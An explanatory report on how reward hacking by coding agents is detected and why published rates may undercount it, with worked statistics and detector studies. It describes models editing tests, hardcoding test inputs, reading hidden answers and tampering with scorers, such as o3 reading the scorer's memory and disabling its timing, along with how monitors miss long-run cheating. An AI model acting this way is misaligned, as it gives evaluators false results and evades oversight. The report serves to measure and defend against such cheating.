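# Detecting reward hacking in long coding-agent runs, and whether it is undercounted

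## Reward hacking in coding agents and how it is counted

A coding agent is a language model with tools that let it read and edit files, run commands, and see their output. Given a task, such as fixing a reported bug, the agent works in a loop. The model writes its reasoning and requests an action, then a surrounding program (the harness, or scaffold) carries out the action and returns the result. This repeats until the model submits an answer or reaches a limit on time or text. One attempt at a task is called a run, and the full record of a run is its transcript. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* distinguishes the transcript, which includes outputs, tool calls, reasoning, and intermediate results, from the outcome, which is the final state of the environment. For example, a flight-booking agent's transcript can end with "Your flight has been booked" while the database holds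 no reservation.

Most coding benchmarks (fixed sets of tasks with automatic scoring) use tests to decide whether a run succeeded, because reading all the code by hand would be slow. A test is a small program that calls the agent's code with chosen inputs and compares the results with the expected ones. SWE-bench Verified, a widely used benchmark, gives agents bug reports from popular Python projects. A solution succeeds only if it makes the failing tests pass without breaking the others.

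*The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (Rogero, 2026), a report from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, describes passing tests as a proxy for working code, because tests cover only some of the inputs that the code must handle. Reward hacking, or cheating, means exploiting this gap to score well in a way that the task's designers did not intend or had forbidden. The term comes from reinforcement learning, in which training strengthens whatever behavior earns a high numerical reward. An evaluation gives no reward, but people use the term there too, because a model that cheats on a test probably learned to cheat in training.

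### The main ways to cheat

An agent with permission to change files can edit the tests so that a failing check passes or disappears. It can also write code that special-cases the inputs the tests use, returning the right output for those and nothing useful for any others. Rogero reprints the reasoning of an OpenAI model in training, which had worked out that a test supplied an empty input and checked only what the program returned. The model planned to report success immediately whenever the input was empty.

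Other agents look for a stored answer in the test environment or on the web. When METR (2026), a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June, the model extracted hidden source code that revealed the expected answer to one task. Agents can also tamper with the scorer, the program that grades the result.

A single run may combine several of these. METR's *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking*, from June 2025, describes a task in which OpenAI's o3 had to write a fast kernel, a small program for a graphics processor. The scorer computed the correct result, then ran o3's kernel, timed it and compared its output with that result. The kernel o3 submitted searched the running scorer's memory for the correct result and returned it. It also disabled the synchronization step that the scorer needed for accurate timing, so it appeared to run almost infinitely fast. METR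 asked o3 ten times whether this plan adhered to the user's intention, and o3 answered "no" every time, so a misunderstanding of the task is unlikely to explain its behavior.

Other cases are harder to classify. METR's working definition in 2026 covers exploiting bugs in the evaluation environment and using strategies that the task disallows. On one programming task in 2025, o3 often wrongly assumed that the answers were available and wrote code to read them. METR counted this as reward hacking but conceded that trying to read answers that don't exist may not be cheating. It excluded another task from its count because models kept using forbidden operations and METR couldn't tell whether they were ignoring the rule or had forgotten it. Anthropic describes a run in which Claude Opus 4.5 found a loophole in an airline's booking policy that got the customer a better result but failed the test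 as written. Careful reviewers could disagree about any of these cases, so some of the variation between published rates will come from how reward hacking is defined, regardless of the detector used.

### From a run to a published rate

METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes the organization's current procedure, which starts with six independent runs on each task, around a thousand in all. Language models and keyword searches flag runs that may contain cheating, and staff flag others by hand. Several human reviewers then check the flagged runs and settle any changes to the scores. Published cheating rates come from processes like this. Each rate is the number of confirmed cases, or of flags where nobody reviews them, divided by some number of runs.

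Even within one evaluation, the method of searching for cheating can differ between sets of tasks. In 2025 METR tested o3 on HCAST, a varied suite of software tasks, and on RE-Bench, a set of machine-learning research problems that each take an expert about eight hours. On HCAST, a language model read o3's outputs and flagged suspected cheating, which people then reviewed. On RE-Bench, METR staff inspected suspiciously high scores, and when they found cheating in a family of tasks, they read every run in that family. They found cheating in 0.7% of HCAST runs, and it was more than 43 times as common on RE-Bench. METR suggests that o3's ability to see the whole scoring function on RE-Bench may explain the gap, and that harder tasks or different scaffolding may have contributed. The more thorough search probably contributed too, so the gap can't be attributed to task length alone.

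Then there is the question of what to divide by. Rogero gathers several figures from 2026 that look comparable and aren't:

- Cursor, the maker of a code editor, had a model audit 731 runs of Claude Opus 4.8 Max on SWE-bench Pro. The auditor judged that 63% of the *successful* solutions had retrieved a known fix instead of deriving one.
- METR found that Claude Opus 4.6 *attempted* to cheat in about 80% of its runs on an early version of a task set called MirrorCode.
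- Anthropic found two successful and sixteen failed attempts by Claude Opus 4.6 to recover the answer key of BrowseComp, a web-research benchmark.

Cursor's figure is a percentage of successful runs only. Successful runs with a retrieved fix would make up about 50% of all runs if the model had solved 80% of its tasks, and about 25% if it had solved 40%. Anthropic's count is two if failed attempts are excluded and eighteen if they are included. Under a strict reading, defining reward hacking as *scoring well* by an illegitimate route excludes failed attempts, but METR includes them. On RE-Bench, reading every run in the affected families turned up far more cases than checking high scores had, because many attempts to cheat didn't work.

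The better count depends on what it is used for. Someone who wants to know how much cheating inflates a benchmark score needs to count how many of the successful runs succeeded by cheating. Failed attempts are just as informative as successful ones about a model's willingness to cheat.

### Recall, false positives, thresholds and AUROC

Suppose an agent makes 1,000 runs and cheats, or tries to, in 100 of them. A detector flags 115 runs, divided as follows (the numbers are invented):

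| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Runs with cheating | 70 | 30 | 100 |
| Honest runs | 45 | 855 | 900 |
| All runs | 115 | 885 | 1,000 |

Recall is the share of cheating runs that the detector flags, here 70 out of 100, or 70%. The false positive rate is the share of honest runs that it flags, here 45 out of 900, or 5%. The detected rate is therefore 115 of the 1,000 runs, or 11.5%, compared with a true rate of 10%. If human reviewers throw out all 45 false alarms, the published rate drops to 7%. The 30 missed runs remain uncounted because reviewers read only the flagged runs.

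Recall is much harder to measure than the false alarms among the flags, because it requires knowing which unflagged runs contain reward hacking. In 2025, METR gathered some evidence on recall by applying two methods to the same RE-Bench runs of an older model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet. It inspected runs with high scores, and it asked a language model to look for reward hacking. Both methods found the same two real cases, the language model found two more, and the score check found one more. The score check therefore caught three of the five known cases and the language model caught four, so their recall on those runs was at most 60% and 80%, and lower if both missed any cases. Five cases are very few, and METR called its monitor crude, but it took the disagreement as a sign that its counts might be significant underestimates.

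Many detectors give each run a score, such as a probability of cheating, and flag those above a chosen threshold. Lowering the threshold raises recall but also produces more false alarms. In a pilot with OpenAI, METR wrote a classifier that rated the likelihood of reward hacking in o3's chain of thought, the reasoning text a model writes before it acts or answers. OpenAI ran it on 2,752 past queries and shared the 15 highest-scoring cases, along with 10 chosen at random from the rest. METR read the flagged cases and confirmed that the classifier had found real reasoning about cheating. This is good evidence that the highest scores were meaningful, but weak evidence about recall because the random sample was so small. If 5% of the remaining 2,737 queries (about 137) had involved cheating, a random sample of 10 would still have contained none of them about 60% of the time.

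AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, summarizes a detector's performance across all thresholds. The curve plots recall against the false positive rate as the threshold changes, and the area equals the probability that a randomly chosen cheating run scores higher than a randomly chosen honest one. AUROC is 1 for a perfect ranking and 0.5 for random scoring.

Two detectors with the same AUROC can differ widely in how much cheating they catch at a low false positive rate. Suppose one detector ranks half of the cheating runs above every honest run but scores the other half no differently from honest runs. Its AUROC is 0.75, and it catches 50% of the cheating with no false alarms. Suppose another ranks half of the honest runs below every cheating run but scores the remaining honest runs no differently from the cheating ones. Its AUROC is also 0.75, but at a false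 positive rate of 5% it catches only 10% of the cheating. For anyone who has to review the flags by hand, recall at a tolerable false positive rate matters more than AUROC.

### Three meanings of "long"

"Long" can mean that a coding task would take a skilled person many hours, that the agent takes many steps (such as edits and commands), or that the transcript contains many tokens (the word fragments that language models read and write).

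These measures often rise together, but not reliably. According to METR, agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete, largely because they take fewer actions, often writing in one go what a person would build up by trial and error. A task that takes a person a day can therefore produce a fairly short transcript. Conversely, a single command that prints an enormous log adds one step but many tokens. METR gives the example of searching for needles in a haystack of 10 million words, which it doesn't regard as a long task because many people could split the haystack between them. Likewise, a thousand one-hour math problems remain a one-hour task done a thousand times. METR's typical long task is more like debugging a complex system, where each fix exposes a new problem that makes sense only to someone who remembers what came before.

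Most studies of detectors vary the number of steps or tokens in a run, not how long the task takes a person, mostly because human time is expensive to measure. Steps and tokens can be counted from a transcript, and an experimenter can lengthen an existing transcript with harmless material while still knowing exactly where the cheating occurs. Measuring human time requires people to do the tasks. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025) drew on more than 800 timed human attempts totaling 2,529 hours. Even so, few of the longest tasks have measured times. When METR (2026) enlarged the task suite in January 2026, the suite had 31 tasks of eight hours or more, and only five of them had measured human times.

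This limits what the cheaper experiments can establish. Extra text makes a cheat harder to find, but a more demanding task can also make it harder to recognize, even for someone reading the relevant code. METR found in its own reviews that telling a clever optimization from a hack can take specialist knowledge and careful reading.

### Time horizons

Human time is also the scale of the best-known measure of AI progress on long tasks. Kwa and colleagues define a model's 50% time horizon as the time humans typically take on tasks that the model completes half the time. Their tasks run from picking out a shell script in a list of four file names (3 seconds) to speeding up a trading simulator with custom graphics-processor code (8 hours). For each model they fit a curve of the form

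P(success) = 1 / (1 + e^(−β(log *h* − log *t*)))

where *t* is the human time for the task and β sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. When *t* equals *h* the exponent is zero and the probability is one half, so *h* is the time horizon. It measures difficulty in units of human labor. METR (2026), in a note on the metric's limitations, warns against taking it for the length of time an AI can work on its own.

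Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, refitted the data from 228 tasks and 26 models and found that difficulty for AI barely rises between 2 and 30 minutes of human time. Raising a time horizon from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than raising it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases. The growth rate looks more robust than the individual horizons. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, allowed for uncertainty in the human times and found that the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variant. However, a systematic error as large as the spread between people would shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3.

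Kwa and colleagues estimated that Claude 3.7 Sonnet had a time horizon of around 50 minutes in early 2025, and that time horizons had doubled about every seven months since 2019. METR's latest update is Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, whose full title includes the words "are getting harder to measure". Faisal (2026) reports in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* that models such as OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra now finish tasks that take a person about a work week, and that the doubling time is roughly 3.6 months.

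People project from short tasks to long ones because long tasks are expensive to build and to time, and the trend on shorter ones has been regular enough to extend. They also want to know how models will do on tasks that take a person a month before anyone has a good test of it.

Cheating can make a time-horizon estimate unreliable. METR normally counts a detected cheat as a failure, which gave GPT-5.6 Sol a time horizon of about 11.3 hours, with a 95% confidence interval from 5 to 40 hours. Counting the same runs as successes gave an estimate above 270 hours. Discarding them gave 71 hours, with an interval from 13 to 11,400 hours, and left several of the most informative long tasks with no data. METR considered none of these estimates robust. All three also depend on which cheats its detectors caught, because a successful cheat that goes unnoticed is counted as an honest success.

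## How missed cases and false alarms distort a measured rate

Cheating that a detector misses lowers the detected rate, and honest runs that it flags by mistake raise it. Let *p* be the true rate of cheating, *r* the detector's recall and *f* its false positive rate. Cheating runs make up a share *p* of all runs, and the detector flags a fraction *r* of them, which adds *p·r* to the detected rate. Honest runs make up the other 1 − *p*, and the detector flags a fraction *f* of those, which adds (1 − *p*)·*f*. The detected rate *q* is the sum:

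q = p·r + (1 − p)·f

In the earlier example of 1,000 runs, *p* was 10%, *r* was 70% and *f* was 5%, so *q* was 7% + 4.5% = 11.5%.

Written as q = f + (r − f)·p, the same equation is a straight line that starts at *f* and has slope *r* − *f*. With 70% recall and 5% false positives, an agent that never cheats still has a detected rate of 5%, and any difference between two agents shrinks to 65% of its true size. The detected rate equals the true rate only where p = f / (f + 1 − r), about 14% for this detector. It is too high when the true rate is below that point and too low when the true rate is above it. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) derives the same crossing point for language models that grade answers.

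If recall and the false positive rate were the same at every run length, the trend in detected rates would be flatter than the true trend but have the same direction. However, *p*, *r* and *f* can all depend on length. The line relating the detected rate to the true rate then differs by length, so a difference in detected rates between two lengths can reflect changes in the agent's behavior, the detector's accuracy, or both.

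### A worked example

In this table of invented numbers, the true rate of cheating doubles each time tasks become four times as long, while recall falls. The last column gives what remains after human reviewers throw out every false alarm.

| Task length | True rate | Recall | Detected rate if *f* stays at 1% | Detected rate if *f* is 1%, 4%, then 12% | Confirmed rate (*p·r*) |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
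| 1 hour | 5% | 90% | 5.5% | 5.5% | 4.5% |
| 4 hours | 10% | 70% | 7.9% | 10.6% | 7.0% |
| 16 hours | 20% | 40% | 8.8% | 17.6% | 8.0% |

With false positives steady at 1%, the detected rate rises by less than a percentage point between 4 and 16 hours, while the true rate doubles from 10% to 20%. Someone who saw only the detected rates would conclude that cheating had almost leveled off.

If the false positive rate rises to 12%, the detected rates look much better, ranging from 5.5% to 17.6% and staying close to the true rate at every run length. But at 16 hours, the detector misses cheating in 12% of all runs and wrongly flags another 9.6%. These errors nearly cancel in the total, even though more than half of the flags at that length are false.

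In practice, false positives and false negatives can partly cancel out. *Do LLM Recommenders Know When They're Hallucinating?* (2026) describes a judge that checked whether recommended titles existed in a catalog. It made 8 false positives and 16 false negatives, but together they moved the measured rate by only 4 percentage points.

Human review of the flags removes the false alarms that would otherwise offset missed cases. If reviewers discard every false alarm, the measured rate is *p·r*, which is 4.5%, 7.0% and 8.0% regardless of the false positive rate. Review makes each published case more trustworthy, but the published rate is then certain to be too low, and by a growing margin if recall falls as runs get longer. This matters for rates like METR's, which are based on flags that people have checked.

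With no false alarms, the detected rate is *p·r*, so halving recall exactly hides a doubling of the true rate. If recall drops by only a quarter, the doubling looks like a 50% rise. With a constant false positive rate *f* above zero, *r* − *f* has to halve to hide the doubling. In the example, recall at 16 hours would have to be 35.5%, rather than 40%, for the detected rate to stay at 7.9%.

### Three ways length can act

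A detector that averages its scores over every step can miss more cheats as runs get longer. Suppose only one step contains the cheat. If the run becomes four times as long, that step contributes a quarter as much to the average, while the random variation in the average only halves, so the cheat stands out half as much. If the variation follows a normal distribution and the threshold is reset at each length to keep false positives at 1%, a detector that starts with 90% recall drops to about 30% in runs four times as long and about 8% in runs sixteen times as long.

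Length can also add evidence. An agent that cheats once may cheat again, and each attempt is another opportunity to catch it. If a detector has a chance *d* of noticing any one attempt, its chance of noticing at least one of *k* attempts is

1 − (1 − d)^k

With *d* at 40%, the detector has a 78% chance of catching at least one of three attempts and a 92% chance of catching at least one of five. This assumes that its results are independent across attempts, which is often too generous. If an agent special-cases a test input the same way in ten files, a judge that mistakes the first instance for ordinary code will probably miss the other nine too, and its recall on such runs will stay close to 40%.

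Longer samples make detection easier when the evidence is spread throughout, as in AI-written text, where every word carries a little. Janga and Zhan (2026), in *How Short Is Too Short?*, simulated a detector that averages a score over tokens. With the false positive rate held at 1%, its recall rose from 4.3% on 10-token passages to about 60% on 200-token passages. The nearest equivalent in coding would be an agent that cheats throughout a run. When an agent edits a single test in a run of several hundred steps, the other steps are more likely to dilute the evidence than add to it.

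Finally, longer runs give an honest agent more chances to do something that looks suspicious. It may open a test file to understand a failure, disable a check while debugging, or delete a file it created by mistake. Suppose a detector flags a run if any step looks suspicious, and each honest step has a 0.1% chance of looking that way. The false positive rate for a run of *n* steps is then 1 − 0.999^n, which is 1.0% for 10 steps, 3.9% for 40 and 14.8% for 160. These figures are close to the false positive rates in the worked example, and they rise only because the runs are longer.

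*Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026) reports a Google DeepMind experiment that shows both dilution and accumulating oddities. The researchers tested probes, which are small classifiers that read a language model's internal states. The probes were meant to detect requests for help with cyberattacks, not reward hacking. The researchers trained most of them and set their thresholds on short inputs, then tested them on long ones, in which the harmless examples averaged more than 900,000 tokens. A probe that averaged over the whole input missed 14% of short attacks and 99% of long ones. A probe that relied on the highest-scoring tokens missed none of the long attacks, but its false positive rate rose from 1% on short harmless inputs to 82% on long ones.

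Two ways of combining the same kind of evidence failed in opposite directions, but neither failure was inevitable. A probe that averaged within ten-token windows and then took the highest window missed 3% of the long attacks and wrongly flagged 1.2% of the long harmless inputs, without training on long inputs. The effect of length depends heavily on how a detector is built, so a result for one detector may not apply to another.

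### What it costs to hold false alarms constant

Someone who reviews flags by hand can't let the false positive rate rise to 15%. The obvious fix is to raise the threshold for longer runs, though this lowers recall.

To keep its false positive rate at 1% in 160-step runs, the detector that flags a run for any one suspicious step can flag only about one honest step in 16,000, compared with one in 1,000 in 10-step runs. If the scores of honest and cheating steps follow normal distributions with the same spread, and the threshold for 10-step runs catches 90% of cheating steps, the stricter thresholds catch about 81% in 40-step runs and 70% in 160-step runs. This decline is much gentler than the averaging detector's, and it comes entirely from the added honest steps, since the cheating step itself is no harder to recognize.

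A stricter threshold lowers recall much more for some detectors than for others. In *HACKTRACE*, Jiang, Li and colleagues (2026) built detectors that read a coding model's internal states, and tested them on 593 runs in which the model had taken a shortcut, usually by editing the tests. They set the thresholds on a separate set of runs. Moving from a threshold set for 1% false positives to one set for 0.1% cut recall from 76% to 17% for one version, but only from 96% to 86% for a version that reread the finished files. Both had AUROCs above 0.97 on these runs, so AUROC gave little indication of the difference. Some judges have low recall even at a looser threshold. *Cheap Reward Hacking Detection* (2026) cites one with an AUROC of 0.95 that caught only 62% of cheating at a 5% false positive rate.

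A fixed threshold's false positive rate can rise or fall as passages get shorter, so the direction also has to be measured. Janga and Zhan took thresholds that gave 5% false positives on human-written passages of 200 tokens and applied them to passages of 10 tokens. The false positive rate rose to 29% for one text detector and fell to 1% for another, because the second detector gave systematically lower scores to short human-written passages. In their simulation, a threshold meant to give 1% false positives gave 29.5% on the shortest passages. Resetting the threshold restored the 1% rate but cut recall from 52.5% to 4.3%. Fixing the threshold can therefore produce quite different trends from fixing the false positive rate, even on the same runs, and a published trend is hard to interpret without knowing which was fixed.

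### Correcting a detected rate

Anyone who knows *r* and *f* can solve the detected-rate formula for the true rate:

p = (q − f) / (r − f)

This is the Rogan-Gladen estimator, named after Walter Rogan and Beth Gladen's 1978 paper on medical screening, *Estimating prevalence from the results of a screening test*. The paper describes the frequency of positive tests as a bad estimate of how common a disease is, and gives the adjustment. In the worked example with 12% false positives, the adjustment changes the detected 17.6% at 16 hours to (17.6 − 12) / (40 − 12) = 20%, the true rate.

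Researchers have recently applied this correction to language-model judges. Lee and colleagues recommend estimating *r* and *f* from a human-labeled calibration set and reporting a confidence interval that reflects the uncertainty in both. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) compares the correction with newer estimators. In *Catching One in Five*, Zhang, Wang and Lei (2026) applied the correction to the automated quality check on an agent that takes food and drink orders. With a recall of around 20%, a detected defect rate of 10% would imply a true rate between 29% and 56%, depending on the false positive rate. They offer this range only as a rough illustration, because they had not measured the false positive rate and had measured recall on recurring patterns of failure, not on individual conversations.

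The correction is accurate only to the extent that the calibration set resembles the runs being corrected. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) estimated a judge's error rates from 164 labeled pairs of items and used them to correct its verdicts on 65,704 pairs. It lists as a limitation the assumption that those rates were constant across the whole set. That assumption is doubtful for coding runs of different lengths. Suppose an analyst measures the worked example's detector on one-hour tasks, finds 90% recall and 1% false positives, and corrects all three detected rates with those figures. If the false positive rate stays at 1%, the corrected rates are 5.0%, 7.8% and 8.8%, which understate the rise in cheating almost as much as the raw rates did.

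When error rates differ between groups, the standard approach in epidemiology is to estimate them separately for each group (Edwards, Zivich and colleagues, 2026, *The Rogan-Gladen estimator for outcome misclassification*). Here that means labeling long runs as well as short ones. Existing benchmarks don't always supply such labels. *RH-Detect* (Quan, Opryshko and colleagues, 2026) left transcripts longer than 32,000 tokens out of its comparison of judges. Even within that limit, the four strongest judges that could be compared had recall 25 to 28 percentage points lower on multi-turn, tool-using runs than on other material, though the two kinds of material differed in much besides length.

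The measured difference between two rates can even have the wrong sign. Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, studied evaluators who calibrate a judge once and reuse the result for two different models. In a test on biology questions, the judges were much better at telling right answers from wrong ones for one model than for the other. The shared correction produced a confidently negative estimate of the accuracy difference between the models, when the true difference was positive. The same reversal can happen when one correction is used for both short and long runs.

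### Why the correction becomes unstable

Even with labels from the right runs, the correction becomes unreliable as *r* approaches *f*. When the two are equal, the detector flags cheating and honest runs equally often. The detected rate is then *f* whatever the true rate is, and the formula divides by zero. Long inputs may bring *r* close to *f*, or below it, for some detectors. Yang, Muhamed and colleagues (2026) found in *Paranoid Monitors* that beyond 30,000 tokens, standard monitors gave harmless runs higher suspicion scores than malicious ones.

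Trouble starts well before *r* and *f* meet, because the formula divides every error by *r* − *f*. With *n* runs to assess, *m* labeled cheating runs and *k* labeled honest ones, the variance of the corrected rate is approximately

[ q(1 − q)/n + p²·r(1 − r)/m + (1 − p)²·f(1 − f)/k ] / (r − f)²

The three terms in the brackets come from the uncertainty in the detected rate, in recall and in the false positive rate. With 500 runs at each length and 50 labeled runs of each kind, the corrected rate at one hour in the worked example is 5%, with a standard error of about 2 percentage points. At 16 hours, with 40% recall and 12% false positives, it is 20% with a standard error of about 15 points, so the data would be compatible with cheating in almost no runs or in nearly half of them. Most of that uncertainty comes from the false positive rate. If its true value is 12% but the estimate from the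 labeled runs is 15%, the corrected rate drops to about 10%, and an estimate of 18% makes it negative.

The same problem occurs with real calibration sets. Edwards and colleagues corrected an HIV survey in which 12 of 225 pregnant participants had tested positive. The correction lowered the estimate from 5.3% to 2.4%, with a standard error of 3.7 percentage points. The standard error was that large mainly because only 32 uninfected people were available to estimate the test's false positive rate. In the catalog study, one set of recommendations had only three labeled examples of nonexistent titles, and three of the four corrected rates came out below zero. Analysts often replace negative rates with zero, but that zero is poor evidence that no cases occurred.

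More labels help up to a point. Lee and colleagues calculate that when the detected rate is 30%, a judge with 90% recall and a 30% false positive rate needs about 200 labels to bring the confidence interval under 10 percentage points, even with unlimited unlabeled cases. Fiedler found that some newer estimators degrade less than Rogan-Gladen when a judge is weak. But they generally need labeled answers from each model being evaluated, so long runs still need labels.

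If the detector flags nothing, the formula cannot correct for missed cases, because a detected rate of zero gives an estimate of zero or less, however low the recall. In one batch of 100 conversations, the automated check that Zhang and colleagues studied reported no failures, while human reviewers confirmed 23 defects. This was partly because the check responded only to crashes, missing replies and a few fixed rules. The judge's written notes often described the defects, but its scoring categories had no place for them. Recall in the formula therefore has to be the recall of the whole process that produces the published number, which can be far lower than that of the model reading the transcript.

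### Why recall measured on known cases is too high

Recall is easiest to measure on cheating that somebody has already found, but this biases the estimate. In the example of 1,000 runs, the detector flagged all 70 cases that reviewers confirmed, so its recall appears to be 100% when it is really 70%.

Medical researchers call this verification bias. Cronin and Vickers (2008), in *Statistical methods to correct for verification bias in diagnostic studies are inadequate*, illustrate it with a hypothetical cancer screening of 500 patients. A scan flags 100 of them, of whom 75 have a biopsy and 50 turn out to have cancer. Of the 400 with normal scans, only 40 have a biopsy, and five have cancer. Among patients with biopsies, the scan found 50 of 55 cancers, an apparent recall of 91%. But if patients without biopsies had cancer at the same rates, there would be about 67 cancers among the 100 flagged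 patients and 50 among the 400 with normal scans. That lowers the recall to 57% and the false positive rate from 42% to about 9%.

Checking a random sample of unflagged runs removes the bias but leaves a noisy estimate. If Cronin and Vickers's 40 biopsies had found four cancers instead of five, the corrected recall would have been 63%, and with none it would have been 100%. In the example of 1,000 coding runs, if reviewers read a random 50 of the 885 unflagged runs, they would find no cheating about one time in six. Finding one case would put recall at 80%, two at 66% and three at 57%. Long transcripts take more time to read, so the sample is likely to be smallest for long runs, where the estimate matters most.

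Even a sensible screen can leave out many cases, as Jiang and colleagues' labels show. They first had a language model judge only coding runs that had passed or changed the visible tests and had long enough solutions. When they later included read-only runs that had failed, runs with emptied test files and runs with short solutions, they found 8,413 more runs with shortcuts, about a quarter of the final total. A detector that caught every case in the first set and none in the second would have had 100% recall by the original labels but about 75% by the completed ones.

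Human readers also miss cases. When Zhang and colleagues had two people independently read the same 80 conversations, one found defects in 15 and the other in 9, with only 8 in common. Seven of the eight disagreements were real defects that one reader had missed.

The cases that people find also tend to be the easy ones. Suppose 60% of cheating in short runs is obvious and 40% is subtle, and a detector catches 90% of the obvious cases and 20% of the subtle ones. Its true recall is 62%. If the people who assembled the known cases had the same chances as the detector of spotting each kind, most of their collection is obvious, and the detector's recall on it is 81%. If only 20% of the cheating in long runs is obvious, true recall falls to 34%, but recall on known cases falls only to 57%. With no false alarms, a doubling of the true rate between short and long runs would then appear as a 10%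 rise in the raw figures. Correcting each length with its own measured recall would raise that to 56%, still well below the true 100% rise. Comparing the catches of two detectors is another way to estimate what both missed, but it has the same problem when the same cases are easy for both to catch.

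## Detecting cheating from tests, code and scores

A test audit looks for cheating in what a run leaves behind, such as the code, test files and score. Some audits also use automatic logs of commands or file accesses, but none requires anyone to interpret the transcript.

Held-out tests are the most familiar kind. The evaluator keeps some of a task's tests hidden, lets the agent work with the rest, and runs both sets at the end. Code that solves the problem in general should pass both, while code that special-cases the visible inputs should fail the hidden ones. This works only if the agent can't find the hidden tests or interfere with them. *The Frontier Must Grow* (2026), a paper on training a small model, sets out a protocol for this:

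1. Check that the project's existing tests pass twice in a row, so that a later failure means something.
2. Move the hidden tests out of the folder the agent receives.
3. When the agent finishes, copy fresh versions of the hidden tests over its work and run them.
4. Fail any solution that changes a protected file.
5. Search the agent's commands and their outputs for the names of hidden files or fragments of their text, and fail the attempt if any turn up.

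The third step re-runs the scorer from a clean copy, so edits to the test files have no effect. It would not have stopped the o3 kernel that read the answer from the scorer's memory, because that cheat was in the submitted code and would have run again with the clean scorer.

Code review can catch some of the cheating that tests miss. A person or program checks the changed lines for the tests' own inputs, altered settings, or a copy of the known fix. Copies are hard to judge because many projects come with their full history in Git, a system that stores past versions of the code. If the benchmark's builders were careless, that history includes the fix. But engineers also have good reasons to read old versions, such as to find the change that caused a bug. *FrogNano* (2026) gives rules for telling legitimate use of the history from cheating. A version that appears in the plain log of the current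 branch must predate the task, so reading it is legitimate. Text that matches the fix isn't evidence of a leak if the same text was already in the project, as when an agent copies an existing pattern into a neighboring file.

A score can also suggest cheating if it is higher than an honest agent could plausibly get. Nobody can predict fair coin flips with more than 50% accuracy except by luck, and luck matters less as the number of flips grows. Someone guessing 20 flips gets at least 60% right about a quarter of the time, but someone guessing 2,000 flips practically never does. Repeated tries make a lucky score more likely. A single set of 20 guesses has about a 6% chance of reaching 70% accuracy, whereas the best of 20 independent sets has about a 70% chance. Long runs give an agent more tries, so a threshold for suspicious scores has to allow for how many the agent made.

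### EvilGenie: three detectors on the same solutions

*EvilGenie* (Gabor, Lynch and Rosenfeld, 2026) compared three detectors on 154 hard problems from LiveCodeBench, a collection of programming-contest problems. Each agent had ten minutes in a folder with the problem, a solution template, a file of test cases and the script that ran them, all of which it could read and edit. The researchers held back 30% of the test cases, up to ten per problem, without telling the agent. They classed nine problems as ambiguous because the tests rejected some valid answers or broke the problem's rules.

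The first detector flagged any solution that passed every visible test but failed at least one hidden test. The second flagged any editing or deletion of the test files. The third was a language model that read the problem and the final solution but not the transcript, so it was closer to an automated code review than to the judges that read whole runs. People then reviewed the flagged solutions.

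The main comparison covered OpenAI's Codex running GPT-5, Anthropic's Claude Code running Claude Sonnet 4, and Google's Gemini CLI running Gemini 2.5 Pro. On the 145 unambiguous problems, reviewers confirmed one case of reward hacking by Codex, three by Claude Code and one by Gemini CLI. On the nine ambiguous problems, they confirmed four, three and two, respectively. Of these 14 cases, 13 involved hardcoded test cases. Claude Code also submitted "heuristic" solutions to about 21% of the unambiguous problems, for example by computing the answer for small inputs and returning a fixed answer for large ones. Gabor and colleagues counted these solutions as misaligned behavior but not as reward hacking.

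The hidden tests caught only seven of the 14 confirmed cheats. They also flagged seven other solutions, of which three were heuristic and four were honest attempts that were too slow or missed an edge case. Of the seven cheats they missed, four passed every hidden test and three failed even the visible ones. A study that looks for cheating only among passing solutions would also have missed those three.

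The check for edited files caught one cheat that the hidden tests missed. Gemini CLI had rewritten the test script to remove its time limit, although its solution was correct. The same check flagged at least five runs in which Gemini CLI had deleted the script after passing the tests, apparently to tidy up. The check could not catch the 13 hardcoded solutions, because none of them involved editing the test files.

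GPT-5 was much better as a judge. On the Codex and Claude Code solutions to unambiguous problems, it raised one false alarm and missed no known cases. On the ambiguous problems, it raised two false alarms and missed two cases, both on a problem with a wrong expected answer. GPT-5 couldn't see the tests, so code written to produce that wrong answer looked like an honest mistake. Overall, it caught 10 of the 12 known cases, a recall of 83%. The reviewers only spot-checked unflagged solutions, so this figure may be affected by the verification bias described earlier.

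Gabor and colleagues warn that cheating is probably much easier to detect in contest problems, where a solution is a single file with one purpose, than in larger codebases with more complex goals. They point out that in ImpossibleBench, a benchmark whose tests contradict the task, judges were much less accurate on SWE-bench problems than on LiveCodeBench problems. Gabor and colleagues also found that newer Anthropic reasoning models cheated less on the problems in their own study, but could not rule out that the models had learned to solve those problems and now cheated on harder ones instead.

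### Planted shortcuts

An evaluator can plant an opportunity to cheat and record whether the agent takes it, instead of searching for cheating afterward. *Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench* (Roth, Bercovich and Efroni, 2026) does this with the 89 tasks of Terminal-Bench 2.1, a benchmark of command-line coding and system-administration work. It adds a folder named "admin" to each task, containing the real solution and the real tests, as if someone had left them there by accident. File watchers in the operating system log every read or write of the planted files, and the scoring script collects the logs at the end.

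Five agents attempted every task under five sets of instructions. The table gives the percentage of completed runs in which the agent accessed the planted files.

| Model | No warning | "Avoid hacking vulnerabilities" | Warned of an information leak | Told not to access solutions or tests | Told not to read the folder |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 34.5 | 15.9 | 5.7 | 0 | 0 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 30.7 | 17.4 | 2.3 | 1.1 | 0 |
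| Kimi K3 | 22.7 | 11.8 | 2.3 | 0 | 0 |
| GLM-5.2 | 44.9 | 25.0 | 5.7 | 3.4 | 4.5 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 47.7 | 59.8 | 52.3 | 7.0 | 16.3 |

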